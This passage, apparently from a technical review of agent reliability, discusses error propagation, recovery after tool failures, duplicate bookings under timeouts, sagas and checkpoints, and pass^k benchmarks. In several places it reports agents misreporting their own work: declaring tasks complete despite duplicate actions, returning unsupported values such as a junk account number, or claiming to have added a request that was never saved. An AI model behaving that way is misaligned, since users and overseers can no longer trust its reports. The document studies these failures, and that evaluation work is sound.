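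Yu and colleagues also tried to use measurements of individual agents to predict how an error spreads. For each agent, they estimated how much of a discrepancy in earlier messages reaches its input and how much of that input discrepancy appears in its output. They then combined these estimates along the path the messages take. In the simplest case, the agents form a chain. If each agent passes on half of the discrepancy it receives, an initial discrepancy of 0.8 shrinks to 0.1 after three agents, but it stays at 0.8 if each agent copies the wrong value exactly.

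The predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the agents in between. The predicted sizes were only slightly more accurate than the simpler method's, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26.

Paired runs also work for a single agent. A developer could replace one student's Canvas ID in a tool result with a wrong one, run the rest of the plan, and compare each later call and the final grades with those of an unaltered run. Kraishan found that even fault-free runs often end differently, so the developer would need several runs of each kind to separate the effect of the wrong ID from this variation.

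The figures for groups are harder to apply to a single agent. It has one context window, so it reads the same wrong ID at every later step, like a group in which every agent has received the error. No other agent holds a separate copy of the right value, but the single agent may have access to separate copies in other toolkits. If Canvas shows the name "Eva Costa" beside 5047 and the email is from Ana, the agent can notice the conflict before it enters the grade.

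### What a bound on distortion can show

A mathematical study of MCP agents reached a more reassuring conclusion about long chains of tool calls. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how far each response departs from an ideal answer, which they call its distortion:

Δ = (1 − λ) × d_facts + λ × d_meaning

Here d_facts is the share of all facts in the response and the ideal answer that appear in only one of the two, with important facts weighted more heavily. d_meaning uses embeddings to compare the overall meaning of the two texts. Both range from 0 to 1, and λ sets their relative weight.

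Suppose the ideal answer contains Ana's name, her email address and the ID 5031, while the agent's answer has the same name and address but the ID 5047. The two answers contain four distinct facts between them and share two, so d_facts is 0.5 if all facts have equal weight. The texts are almost identical, so d_meaning might be 0.02. With λ at 0.5, the distortion is 0.26.

The total distortion *D*(*T*) is the sum of the distortion at each of the *T* steps. The proof tracks the best forecast of this total as each new response arrives. These forecasts form a martingale, meaning the next revision is zero on average, because if the next forecast were expected to be higher, the current one would already be too low.

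The proof also needs a limit on how much one response can change the forecast. Fan and colleagues obtain it by assuming that the influence of a response fades. A different response at one step can change the distortion *k* steps later by at most α(β*B*)^(*k*−2), for *k* of 2 or more. In this expression, α is at most 1, β is the rate at which influence fades, and *B* is the largest number of later queries that one response directly influences. The product β*B* must be below 1. A standard inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − η:

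D(T) ≤ E[D(T)] + c√(2T ln(1/η)), where c = 1 + α/(1 − βB)

E[*D*(*T*)] is the expected total. The second term grows with the square root of *T*, so making a chain four times as long only doubles the margin above the expected total. Fan and colleagues conclude that distortion grows at most linearly and that errors cannot build up exponentially. The linear limit follows from how distortion is measured, because no step can add more than 1 to the total. The proof's main contribution is the limit on how far a run's total can differ from the expected total.

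Fan and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two tools that returned stored responses. Distortion grew by about 0.5 per step in chains of 10 to 60 calls. For Qwen2-7B, the total after ten calls averaged 5.26, below the calculated limit of 9.15. But the total could not exceed 10, so this was a weak test of the limit.

They also report that a higher λ reduced distortion by 80%. But λ is only a weight in the measure. When it is raised from 0 to 1, wrong facts no longer count toward the score, but the responses are no more accurate.

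Their practical advice is to re-ground an agent, meaning to have it consult an authoritative source again, about every nine steps. The number comes from a formula for when the influence of an earlier response falls below a threshold ε:

H = log(ε) / log(β)

With β at 0.7 and ε at 0.05, this gives 8.4, which they round up to 9. The formula gives a re-grounding interval of five steps if errors fade quickly, with β at 0.5, and 29 steps if they persist, with β at 0.9. This is odd, because an agent whose errors last longer would seem to need more frequent checks. Re-grounding is still sensible, but a better time for it in the homework task would be just before the agent enters a grade.

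A limit on distortion doesn't limit how often tasks fail, because total distortion can grow linearly while the success rate falls exponentially. Suppose each step independently has a 5% chance of a completely wrong response, with a distortion of 1, and all other responses are perfect. The expected total distortion then grows by 0.05 per step, and deviations from it grow with the square root of the number of steps, as Fan and colleagues predict. But if a single wrong response makes a plan fail, the agent completes only 36% of its 20-step plans.

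The measure also gives little weight to some serious errors. If Ana's wrong ID is the only mistake in 120 handovers, the average distortion is about 0.002, but two students have the wrong grade. By contrast, Fan and colleagues found an embedding distance of 0.35 between two sentences that both put a meeting on Monday at 3 pm. Identifiers also may not satisfy the assumption of fading influence, because a wrong ID in the agent's notes is still just as wrong a hundred steps later.

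### Whether long plans fail faster than expected

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and concluded, much more pessimistically, that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer. This does not contradict the result on distortion, which concerns a different quantity. It also follows from the compounding argument, since *p*ⁿ is nonlinear in *n*.

But Albayaydh and colleagues suggest that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would imply. One of their main pieces of evidence is METR's finding that agents completed nearly all tasks that take people less than four minutes and under 10% of those that take more than four hours. An agent with a constant failure rate and a half-life of 59 minutes would have almost the same results, completing about 95% of four-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

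They also cite TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which GPT-4 satisfied many individual requirements for a trip but produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. That shows how hard it is to meet many conditions at once, which is a problem for short plans too. Their more direct evidence on length comes from web agents, whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task followed a long history of interaction. The agents lost track of the goal and repeated themselves, even though the information they needed was still in the context window.

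The narrative review compares findings without combining the data or fitting a curve. It proposes a "no-recovery bottleneck" as a possible mechanism, in which agents rarely detect an early error and return to a correct state. In the two-state model, however, an agent that never recovers has a success rate of exactly (1 − *e*)ⁿ, the same as under a constant failure rate. Success falls faster than that only if the error rate rises during the task, as it does with self-conditioning or a crowded context window.

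## Recovering from an error: other routes, retries and undoing changes

The two-state model above implies that an agent can finish long plans despite frequent errors, as long as it keeps repairing them. The difficulty of a repair depends on what the agent has already done. It can repeat a failed search, but if it has paid for a flight and then finds the hotel full, it has to find another hotel or deal with a flight the user may no longer want.

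### Four parts of a recovery

Recovery can involve four acts: noticing the error, retrying the step, replanning by another route, and undoing changes. Suppose again that an agent has entered Ana's 10 under Eva's Canvas ID, replacing Eva's 0. The table shows how each act could fail even if the agent would have succeeded at the other three.

| Act | What the agent should do | How this act alone can fail |
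|---|---|---|
| Noticing | See that Canvas shows Eva's name beside the new grade | It sees only that the call succeeded, and moves on |
| Retrying | Call the grading tool again with Ana's ID | It knows that the ID was wrong but sends the same one again |
| Replanning | Upload a file of grades if the grading tool stops responding | It keeps calling the tool that has stopped responding |
| Undoing | Give Eva back her 0 | It gives Ana her 10 but leaves Eva's 10 in place |

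Many errors need only some of these steps. For example, a failed search leaves nothing to undo. An agent that emails the wrong person can't unsend the message by replanning.

### How agents respond to an error message

In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do immediately after a call fails. They built an environment with 1,780 scientific tools that return detailed error messages, and gave models 259 multi-step problems from physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. They calculated four rates from 6,617 errors, and the table gives the median of each rate across models.

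| Rate | What it counts | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | After an error, the next action differs in any way from the failed one | 32.9% |
| Tuning | When the agent calls the same tool with different arguments, the call succeeds | 6.6% |
| Switching | When the agent changes to a different tool or strategy, the next action succeeds | 15.3% |
| Loop escape | After an error, the agent does not repeat the identical call and fail again | 35.7% |

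The typical model therefore repeated the identical call after about two-thirds of errors. Repeating a call can work if a server was briefly overloaded, but these retries seldom succeeded. The medians of the first and last rates differ by less than three percentage points, and the two rates would be equal if every identical retry had failed.

Tuning and switching cover only cases where the agent changed something, so they are not shares of all errors. A call that runs without an error can also count as a success even if it brings the agent no closer to the answer. None of the four rates can be used as the repair rate in the two-state model, because agents also have to repair errors that produce no message.

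Recovery also varied over the course of a task. Shen and colleagues calculated how often a correct action immediately followed a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 40% at steps 2–3, 57% at steps 6–7, 9% at steps 8–9 and 63% at steps 10–12. The rate for Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low. Shen and colleagues conclude that strong models can get through a difficult middle phase. But only runs of at least ten steps can contribute to the final figure, so the rebound may partly reflect which runs lasted that long.

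Training can improve recovery. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on example runs, some of which included a failed call, its error message and a corrected call. The model solved 23.4% of the problems before training, 26.6% after training on examples without errors, and 30.1% after training on examples that included them. GPT-5, the best model in the study, solved 41.3%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

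### Finding another route: PlanBench-XL

Changing the arguments does not help if the tool itself is broken. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can then reach the answer with other tools. In each of its 327 tasks, the agent has to find a piece of information about a retail purchase. For example, it receives the ID of a delivery attempt and has to find the authorization code of the payment. No single tool converts one into the other, so the agent might have to go from the delivery to the shipment, then to the order, the return, the refund and finally the payment. The shortest solution to each task takes between five and nine tool calls.

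The agent cannot see the full list of 1,665 tools. It searches by describing the information it has, the information it wants, or both, and receives at most 30 tools per search. Only 185 work properly. Another 925 are unreliable variants whose descriptions disclose the problem, such as values from an outdated copy. The researchers use the remaining 555, three replacements for each working tool, to block routes.

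When a tool is blocked, the agent's search returns replacements. The table shows the three kinds of replacement for a tool that looks up a refund's status.

| Replacement | What the agent can tell before calling it | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | Nothing, because it looks like the original | An error message, such as "endpoint unavailable" |
| Silent failure | Nothing, because it looks like the original | A wrong value, such as "tuna" |
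| Misleading substitute | Its description reveals a different function | The status of the order instead of the refund |

Blocking always leaves at least one route to the answer, and every model faces the same blocked tools.

Without blocking, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 77.06% of tasks correct, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 63.08%. GPT-5.4 scored 51.90%. Its score fell to around 30% when blocking left only one route, and to 11.36% when the remaining route was the longest one. Longer routes are harder even without blocking, so poor replanning does not explain all of the last drop.

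Liu and colleagues blocked the same tools in each condition and changed only how the replacements behaved. All four models they tested this way scored lowest when the replacements failed silently. In a condition with all three kinds of replacement, agents used the value from a silent failure in a later call 42.2% of the time. They never did this with an error message, although they sometimes searched for the next tool as if the failed call had worked. Misleading substitutes made up at most 3% of the replacements that any model called.

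An agent can recover from an explicit error and then miss a silent one, as happened in one GPT-5.4 run. The agent had reached the last step and needed an account number. The first tool reported that the endpoint was temporarily unavailable, so the agent tried a similar tool. That tool returned `aaabbbundefined` without an error message, and the agent gave this as the account number.

The benchmark stops some of these errors from spreading by rejecting a call if an argument comes from an unreliable tool. This gives the agent another chance to notice the problem. A real application might accept the value if it had the right format.

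### Why failed runs did not get back on course

To find out where runs went wrong, Liu and colleagues checked whether each call produced a new value that at least one correct route needed. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs without blocking, and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never made progress again.

Across four models, only 3.0% of failures were runs where the agent returned to a useful route but still did not finish. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents rarely recover. However, like other studies of failed runs, their study leaves out the agents that recovered and succeeded.

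In failed runs, agents had already found at least one tool that would have advanced the task before 78.0% of their unhelpful calls, or 71.1% with blocking. Agents tended to use tools from their latest searches, while many of the useful ones came from earlier searches. Forgetting does not fully explain the failures, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool appeared again in a recent search after the agent had gone off course, and agents still often failed to choose it.

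Giving agents more time did not help much. In one experiment, the researchers told the agent to keep exploring whenever it tried to stop with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than five percentage points. A real harness could not do this reliably, because it could not identify which answers were wrong.

The models also ended their failed runs differently. Without blocking, GPT-5.4 reported in 77.3% of its failures that it could not find the answer, although the instructions stated that every task was solvable. Llama 3.3 70B gave an unsupported value in 81.7% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without finding an answer in 90.8%. A user can respond more easily to an admission of failure than to a wrong account number.

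Some failed runs ended with the right value. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered one question with `pm_9001`, the correct payment method, but it had looked up the customer's default payment method instead of the one used for that purchase. The benchmark counts such answers as wrong. This is reasonable, because customers do not always pay with their default method.

PlanBench-XL covers one invented retail domain, and GPT-5.2 generated its tools, data and questions. Its tools only look up stored values. Even a tool that represents an action just returns something like a confirmation code from the database, so an agent can retry it freely and never has anything to undo.

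### Plans that change records in several applications

A database can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. No such transaction covers an airline, a hotel and a railway, because each keeps its own records. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The trip needs five bookings, and each has an action that can cancel it.

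| Step | Booking | Action that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight from San Francisco to Berlin | Cancel the flight, for a fee if one applies |
| 2 | Hotel in Berlin | Cancel the room under the hotel's terms |
| 3 | Train from Berlin to Cologne | Cancel the tickets under the railway's terms |
| 4 | Hotel in Cologne | Cancel the room under the hotel's terms |
| 5 | Flight from Cologne to San Francisco | Cancel the flight, for a fee if one applies |

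Suppose an agent books a flight to Berlin, a room there and a train to a second city, but then fails to book a room in the second city. If it stops with an error message, the first three bookings remain, and the user is worse off than if the agent had never started.

### Timeouts and duplicate actions

The agent first has to find out whether step 4 failed. If the hotel replies that it is full, there is no booking. If the call times out, the request may never have arrived, or the hotel may have booked the room but its reply was lost. Retrying could book a second room, while moving on could leave the user without one.

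The problem disappears if the call is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as making it once. Setting Ana's grade to 10 is idempotent, although a late retry could overwrite a correction the teacher made in the meantime. Booking a room or sending an email is not idempotent, but a service can make such calls safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique code that the agent sends with the request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original booking instead of making another.

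*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests how agents handle timeouts and similar faults. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and a ticket system, and most of their tools do not accept keys. Li inserted faults into calls that change records, then checked a ledger of what each service had done. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs, and most of the instructions told the agent to do everything exactly once. The table shows how often the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action.

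| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service completed it, but the reply went missing | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service completed it but reported an internal error | Error | 8% |
| The service completed it 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

These are rates for runs in which Li had inserted the fault, so they do not show how often agents duplicate real bookings.

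The strong models did well in the first case because they checked for the result before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of such runs. Checking did not help when the first request was still in progress, because the agent found no record, sent the request again, and both went through. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent received an ordinary success response and had no reason to check.

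Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of a delayed request. Suppose an agent resends a request if it finds no booking within ten minutes. Resending is right if the hotel never received the original. But if the original will go through after an hour, the agent still finds no booking in those ten minutes, so it resends the request and the user gets two rooms.

Waiting works only if the service has a known maximum delay. When every delay was 90 seconds, a harness that waited at least two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right, with each action happening exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised the figure only to 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes.

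Idempotency keys worked much better. When Li changed the services to accept a key with every such call, agents added one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. But the retry has to use the same key as the first attempt. Agents retried 432 delayed requests with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to duplicates. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

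Software can create the key instead of leaving it to the model. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that compute the key from selected arguments and, by default, return the stored result if the same key arrives again within 24 hours. A repeated request then cannot create a second support ticket. But a user who wants two similar tickets on the same day may get only one if the selected arguments are identical.

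Some safeguards made agents less reliable. Client software often repeats failed calls automatically, before the model sees an error. When Li allowed up to three of these automatic retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Another safeguard was to tell the model that the harness would check for an existing result before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human operator for help less often. Its duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness could not detect requests in progress either.

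Agents were more careful when they could not look up the result of an action. The strong models then asked the operator in 87% of the runs where the action had already gone through or was about to, and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could look up the result, they duplicated about 30% of non-idempotent actions. The simulated operator could see what the service had done and always answered truthfully, which a real operator might not be able to do.

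Ordinary users seldom tell an agent to do everything exactly once. When Li removed this instruction, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that the agent could have resolved by checking. An agent's final report is also a poor safeguard, because in the main experiment agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

### Compensating actions and the saga pattern

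Suppose the agent has established that the hotel in Cologne is full. It can look for another hotel or cancel the trip. For the second case, Chang and Geng use the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step *T* with a compensating action *C* that reverses it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. When step 4 of the trip fails, the full sequence is:

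T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

The agent cancels the train, then the hotel in Berlin, then the flight. If, for example, the train ticket cost $60 and is non-refundable, the hotel allows free cancellation, and the airline charges a $150 fee, the user loses $210 and has no bookings. If another hotel in Cologne costs $40 more than the first and fits the budget, the agent should try to book it before cancelling anything.

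Compensation also requires the agent to record the confirmation number and cancellation deadline of every booking. The deadlines matter because a long search for another hotel could outlast the free cancellation period. Cancellation requests can time out too, so they should be idempotent.

Someone also has to decide which action undoes the effect of each tool. SagaLLM relies on a language model to find this compensating action, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes this because the model can hallucinate. Developers could avoid the problem by specifying the compensating action when they write the tool.

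Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four models from 2024 and early 2025 on four scheduling problems, which did not include the booking example. They present these as case studies and give no success rates. In one, friends are travelling to a wedding when an accident near the airport triples travel times. DeepSeek R1's new plan had one friend, Pat, set off for the airport at 1:05 pm, although under the original plan Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that lost track of a completed booking in the same way would pay for the same flight twice. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions to prevent such mistakes.

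Chang and Geng state that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible, and that plan got everyone to the wedding on time. The study supports keeping a log of completed actions, but it offers no evidence about how reliably an agent can cancel real bookings.

### Checkpoints and held-back actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state to which a system can return after an error. Restoring it brings back the agent's notes and files but does not change an airline's or hotel's records. If the agent returns to a checkpoint from before step 2, it loses its record of the Berlin hotel booking, which the hotel still has, and may book a second room. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, warns of such duplicates when a system repeats actions after a restart. Li describes one solution, AgentRewind,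 which logs the results of external calls. After returning to a checkpoint, it supplies the logged results instead of making the calls again.

Another approach is to delay changes until the whole plan is ready. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes local changes in a separate copy of the files and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. At the end, it checks them all together. If they pass, it applies the changes and sends the messages and requests. Otherwise, it discards them all.

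Checking the actions together can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one of Cordon's examples, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarizes them, and prepares a message for a group chat. Each step is routine, but the message could expose the key. In 45 test workflows with risks of this kind, ordinary execution let every violation through. Methods modelled on existing safeguards stopped 14 of them in time, and Cordon stopped all 45.

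Cordon also undid local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume afterwards in all 15 checks. The rollback tests used only five scripted runs, and Chen and colleagues say the guarantee covers only local changes. Once a message has left the outbox, the system can record it and help compensate for it, but cannot take it back.

An outbox also cannot hold back an action if a later step needs its result. The agent can leave an email until the end of the plan, but it often has to book a flight earlier, because the price and the seat may be gone by then and the next step may need the confirmation number. This seriously limits the use of an outbox in cross-toolkit tasks, which depend on results from earlier steps. Some services offer a compromise, such as holding a seat for a day without payment.

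*GoEX* (2024) proposed letting users check the result after an agent has acted and reverse it if necessary, with limits on possible damage. But of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined, only 27 included any way to roll back changes.

### Actions that an agent cannot undo

How far an agent can reverse an action depends on the application and on how soon it notices the mistake.

| Action | What the agent can do afterwards | What remains |
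|---|---|---|
| Change a grade | Restore the old grade, if it kept a record | The student may have seen the wrong one |
| Book a hotel | Cancel, if the terms allow it | A possible fee |
| Charge a card | Refund the payment | The customer was without the money for a time |
| Delete a file | Restore it, if a backup exists | Changes made since the backup are lost |
| Send an email | Send a correction | The recipient still has the original |

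For this reason, LIMBO counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. A check of the final state could miss the duplicate because the refund would have corrected the balance.

Agents do not seem to take extra care with actions they cannot reverse. In Li's experiment, agents that got an unclear result repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

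A harness can require the user's confirmation before an irreversible step. This works best if the user sees the exact recipient, amount or record, and where each value came from. A user asked to approve "enter grade 10 for user 5047" could not tell from the request that the ID belongs to Eva but the work is Ana's. Confirmation also does not prevent duplicates, since an approved payment can still go through twice if it is retried after a timeout.

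The order of the steps matters too. If the user also wants the agent to email the itinerary to a colleague, the agent should first make all five bookings, check each one with the airline, hotel or railway, and correct any errors. It can then show the user the finished email and send it last, so that no later failure can make it wrong.

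## How reliability is measured

An agent may cancel a booking correctly in one run and send the cancellation twice in the next, even when the request and the records are the same. Evaluators therefore run each task several times. The reliability they report depends on how they combine the results and what they count as success.

### Succeeding once, at least once and every time

Three measures are common, and evaluators average each of them over all the tasks in a benchmark:

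- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
- pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

Here *k* counts attempts at a whole task, whereas *n* in the compounding argument counted steps within one attempt.

Researchers who test code-writing models often use pass@k, because they can run each program and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They argued that customer service needs an agent that succeeds consistently. The same applies to most work that changes records. If an agent grades the same homework three times in Canvas, the teacher cannot keep just the best attempt, because the other two have also changed the grades.

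Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on the other measures.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The first agent is easier to use safely because its users can learn which tasks to keep for themselves, whereas the second might fail at any task. If an agent's pass@1 is *p* and its attempts are independent, its pass^k lies between *p*ᵏ, as for the second agent, and *p*, as for the first. It is closer to *p* if the agent's failures are concentrated in a few tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench for Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by pass@1, which gives 1 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second.

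### Estimating pass^k

Suppose an evaluator runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times. The estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The first formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes, and the second gives the share that contain at least one success.

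The first formula can give surprising results for a single task. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and only one of them leaves out both failures. The estimate of pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or 2.2%. But an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed eight times in a row with probability 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

The formula is still unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average. The table shows what could happen in ten runs if the true success rate is 80%.

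| Successes in ten runs | Chance of this result | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

The average of the estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 16.8%, the correct value. But no single set of ten runs can produce that value, and the estimate typically misses it by about 30 percentage points. Averaging over 100 such tasks would reduce the typical error to about 3 points, so the formula works well for a large benchmark but gives an imprecise estimate for any one task.

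A simpler method is to raise the observed success rate to the power *k*. This gives 16.8% for eight successes in ten, which looks more sensible, but the method is biased upwards. If the true success rate is 80%, its estimate of pass^8 from ten runs averages 28.7%, because lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it.

### What counts as success

All these measures need a rule for marking each run as a success or a failure. Each of the three main kinds of rule misses different errors.

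| What the evaluator checks | An error it can miss | A good run it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the calls match a reference sequence | The network delivers a correct booking request twice, so the hotel has two bookings | The agent repeats a search after a temporary fault |
| The final answer | The agent reports a grade that it never entered | The answer is right but has an unexpected wording |
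| The final state of the records | The agent changes the right booking without checking the caller's identity | The agent reaches a different but equally good result |

The first rule restricts the steps an agent can take but may still miss a wrong result. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of a check that compares only the names of the tools called. It would reject an agent that skipped an unnecessary lookup of the customer's profile but accept one that called the right tools in the right order and changed someone else's booking. Comparing the arguments too would catch the wrong booking but reject even more good runs.

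Checking the final answer works for questions that have one answer. GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web browsing and files, accepts only answers that exactly match a reference, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. MCP-Atlas instead scores the individual claims in an answer. Neither method is enough for a task that changes records. In another of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for a hotel room away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent replies that it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty.

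Checking the final state catches that error if the evaluator looks at enough records. If a script checks only Ana's grade, it will miss a wrong grade that the agent entered for Eva. *Agent-Diff* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares the whole environment before and after the run, so it can also detect changes to unrelated records. But the final state does not show what the agent told the user, or whether it broke a rule along the way.

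Some benchmarks combine several checks. For airline and retail tasks, τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, checks both the database and whether the agent gave the user the necessary information (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026). *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) also lets evaluators require a particular action, such as issuing a refund.

A mistake in the answer key can matter more than the choice of rule. Rabanser and colleagues report that other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. If the key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly will fail every time, which lowers pass^k but makes the agent look perfectly consistent. Developers have since corrected the airline and retail tasks.

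### ThinkingBox: 507 tasks, 20 attempts each

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, combined repeated runs with a strict check of the final state. They built ThinkingBox, Microsoft's environment for testing agents, and a benchmark of 507 tasks for it. In each task, the agent works for one of five invented organisations: a shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk or a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. A task might be to refund part of an order or add a driver to a policy. The researchers modelled the tasks on confidential support cases and invented all the records.

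Every run starts with a fresh copy of the records. GPT-5.4-mini plays the user, who often leaves details out of the first message and supplies them only if the agent asks. When the conversation ends, software compares the records with the one correct final state for that task. It first compares hashes (short codes calculated from the data, which differ if the data differ), then lists the differences field by field. The run fails if a value is wrong, an update is missing or there is an extra record. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message, for example to see whether it warns that a room preference is not guaranteed.

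The table shows how many of the 507 tasks each of five models passed in none, some or all of 20 attempts.

| Model | pass@1 | Never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 resemble the two hypothetical agents with equal pass@1. Kimi-K3 passed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 13% every time, while GPT-6 Astra passed 71% at least once and 46% every time. A company could identify many of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra does reliably and give the rest to staff, but it would have to check Kimi-K3's results on most tasks.

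The percentage of tasks that a model always passed is the unbiased estimate of pass^20, because *n* and *k* are both 20. Microsoft reports this figure as 25.25% for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues report 30.62% for the same model because they raise each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes still counts as 0.36 of a task. They chose this method because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than 20 successes, which makes it hard to compare models on difficult tasks. However, their pass^20 for Claude Opus 5 equals the percentage of tasks it always passed, so the published column appears to mix the two methods.

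A task counts as always passed only if all twenty runs succeed, but a run can fail for reasons other than the agent's mistakes. The evaluators count API and other system errors as failures, and the simulated user sometimes makes mistakes. Two language models checked 19,390 of the simulated user's replies and flagged 6.3% for an important unsupported claim or a contradiction. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flagged replies they sampled, so the true rate may be lower, but even one such reply could make a run fail.

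### How often a run looked right but left wrong records

Li and colleagues also tested how well simpler checks would have worked. They counted how many of the 79,853 failed runs by 12 models would have passed each of three increasingly strict checks.

| What the simpler check requires | Failed runs that pass it |
|---|---|
| The agent ends with a completed reply and no question | 84.9% |
| The agent also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
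| The last tool result also contains no explicit error | 67.2% |

The same 12 models succeeded in 41,827 runs, or only 34% of their runs. Even if all of these successes passed the strictest of the three checks, more than half of the runs that passed it would be failures. That proportion would be lower for models that succeeded more often.

Some of the runs in the 67.2% may include an earlier call that returned an error. In a separate analysis of 14 models, an average of 79.9% of failed runs contained a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. Only 10.3% were classified as runs with no such unresolved problem in which the agent changed records but the records were still wrong. However, the researchers gave each run one label and checked for tool problems first, so a run with both kinds of mistake counts only as a tool problem. The 10.3%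 is therefore probably an underestimate of how often a successful call made a wrong change.

In the comparison of records, about 78% of the failed runs had a wrong value in some field, 43% had an extra record or change, and 25% lacked a required one. A run could have several of these faults. A script that looked only for the expected update would miss the extra changes.

ThinkingBox doesn't check the final message in 477 of its tasks, so an agent can make the right changes, describe them wrongly and still pass. Each task has only one acceptable final state, which excludes work with several reasonable outcomes. The simulated user always cooperates and never changes the goal. A task may involve several business systems, such as bookings and support tickets, but the hotel company's tools all come from one MCP server. Tools from unrelated developers would probably have more mismatches.

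### Rewording requests and breaking tools

Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary on the same task. Real users phrase the same request differently, and real tools sometimes fail. In a small trial of 19 simulated conversations, Agarwal and colleagues found that an agent's success rate on the same task was 50% with one simulated personality and 100% with another.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) varied the wording of requests, the rate of tool failures and the number of runs together. It measured R(k, ε, λ), which is pass^k when requests are reworded to degree ε and tools fail at rate λ. Setting ε and λ to zero gives the ordinary pass^k. Lighter rewording replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats and reordered conditions. The heavier level added irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through the request. Tool faults included timeouts, rate limits, partial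 responses and changed field names. Scripts checked the final state, so an agent could take a different route after a rewording and still succeed.

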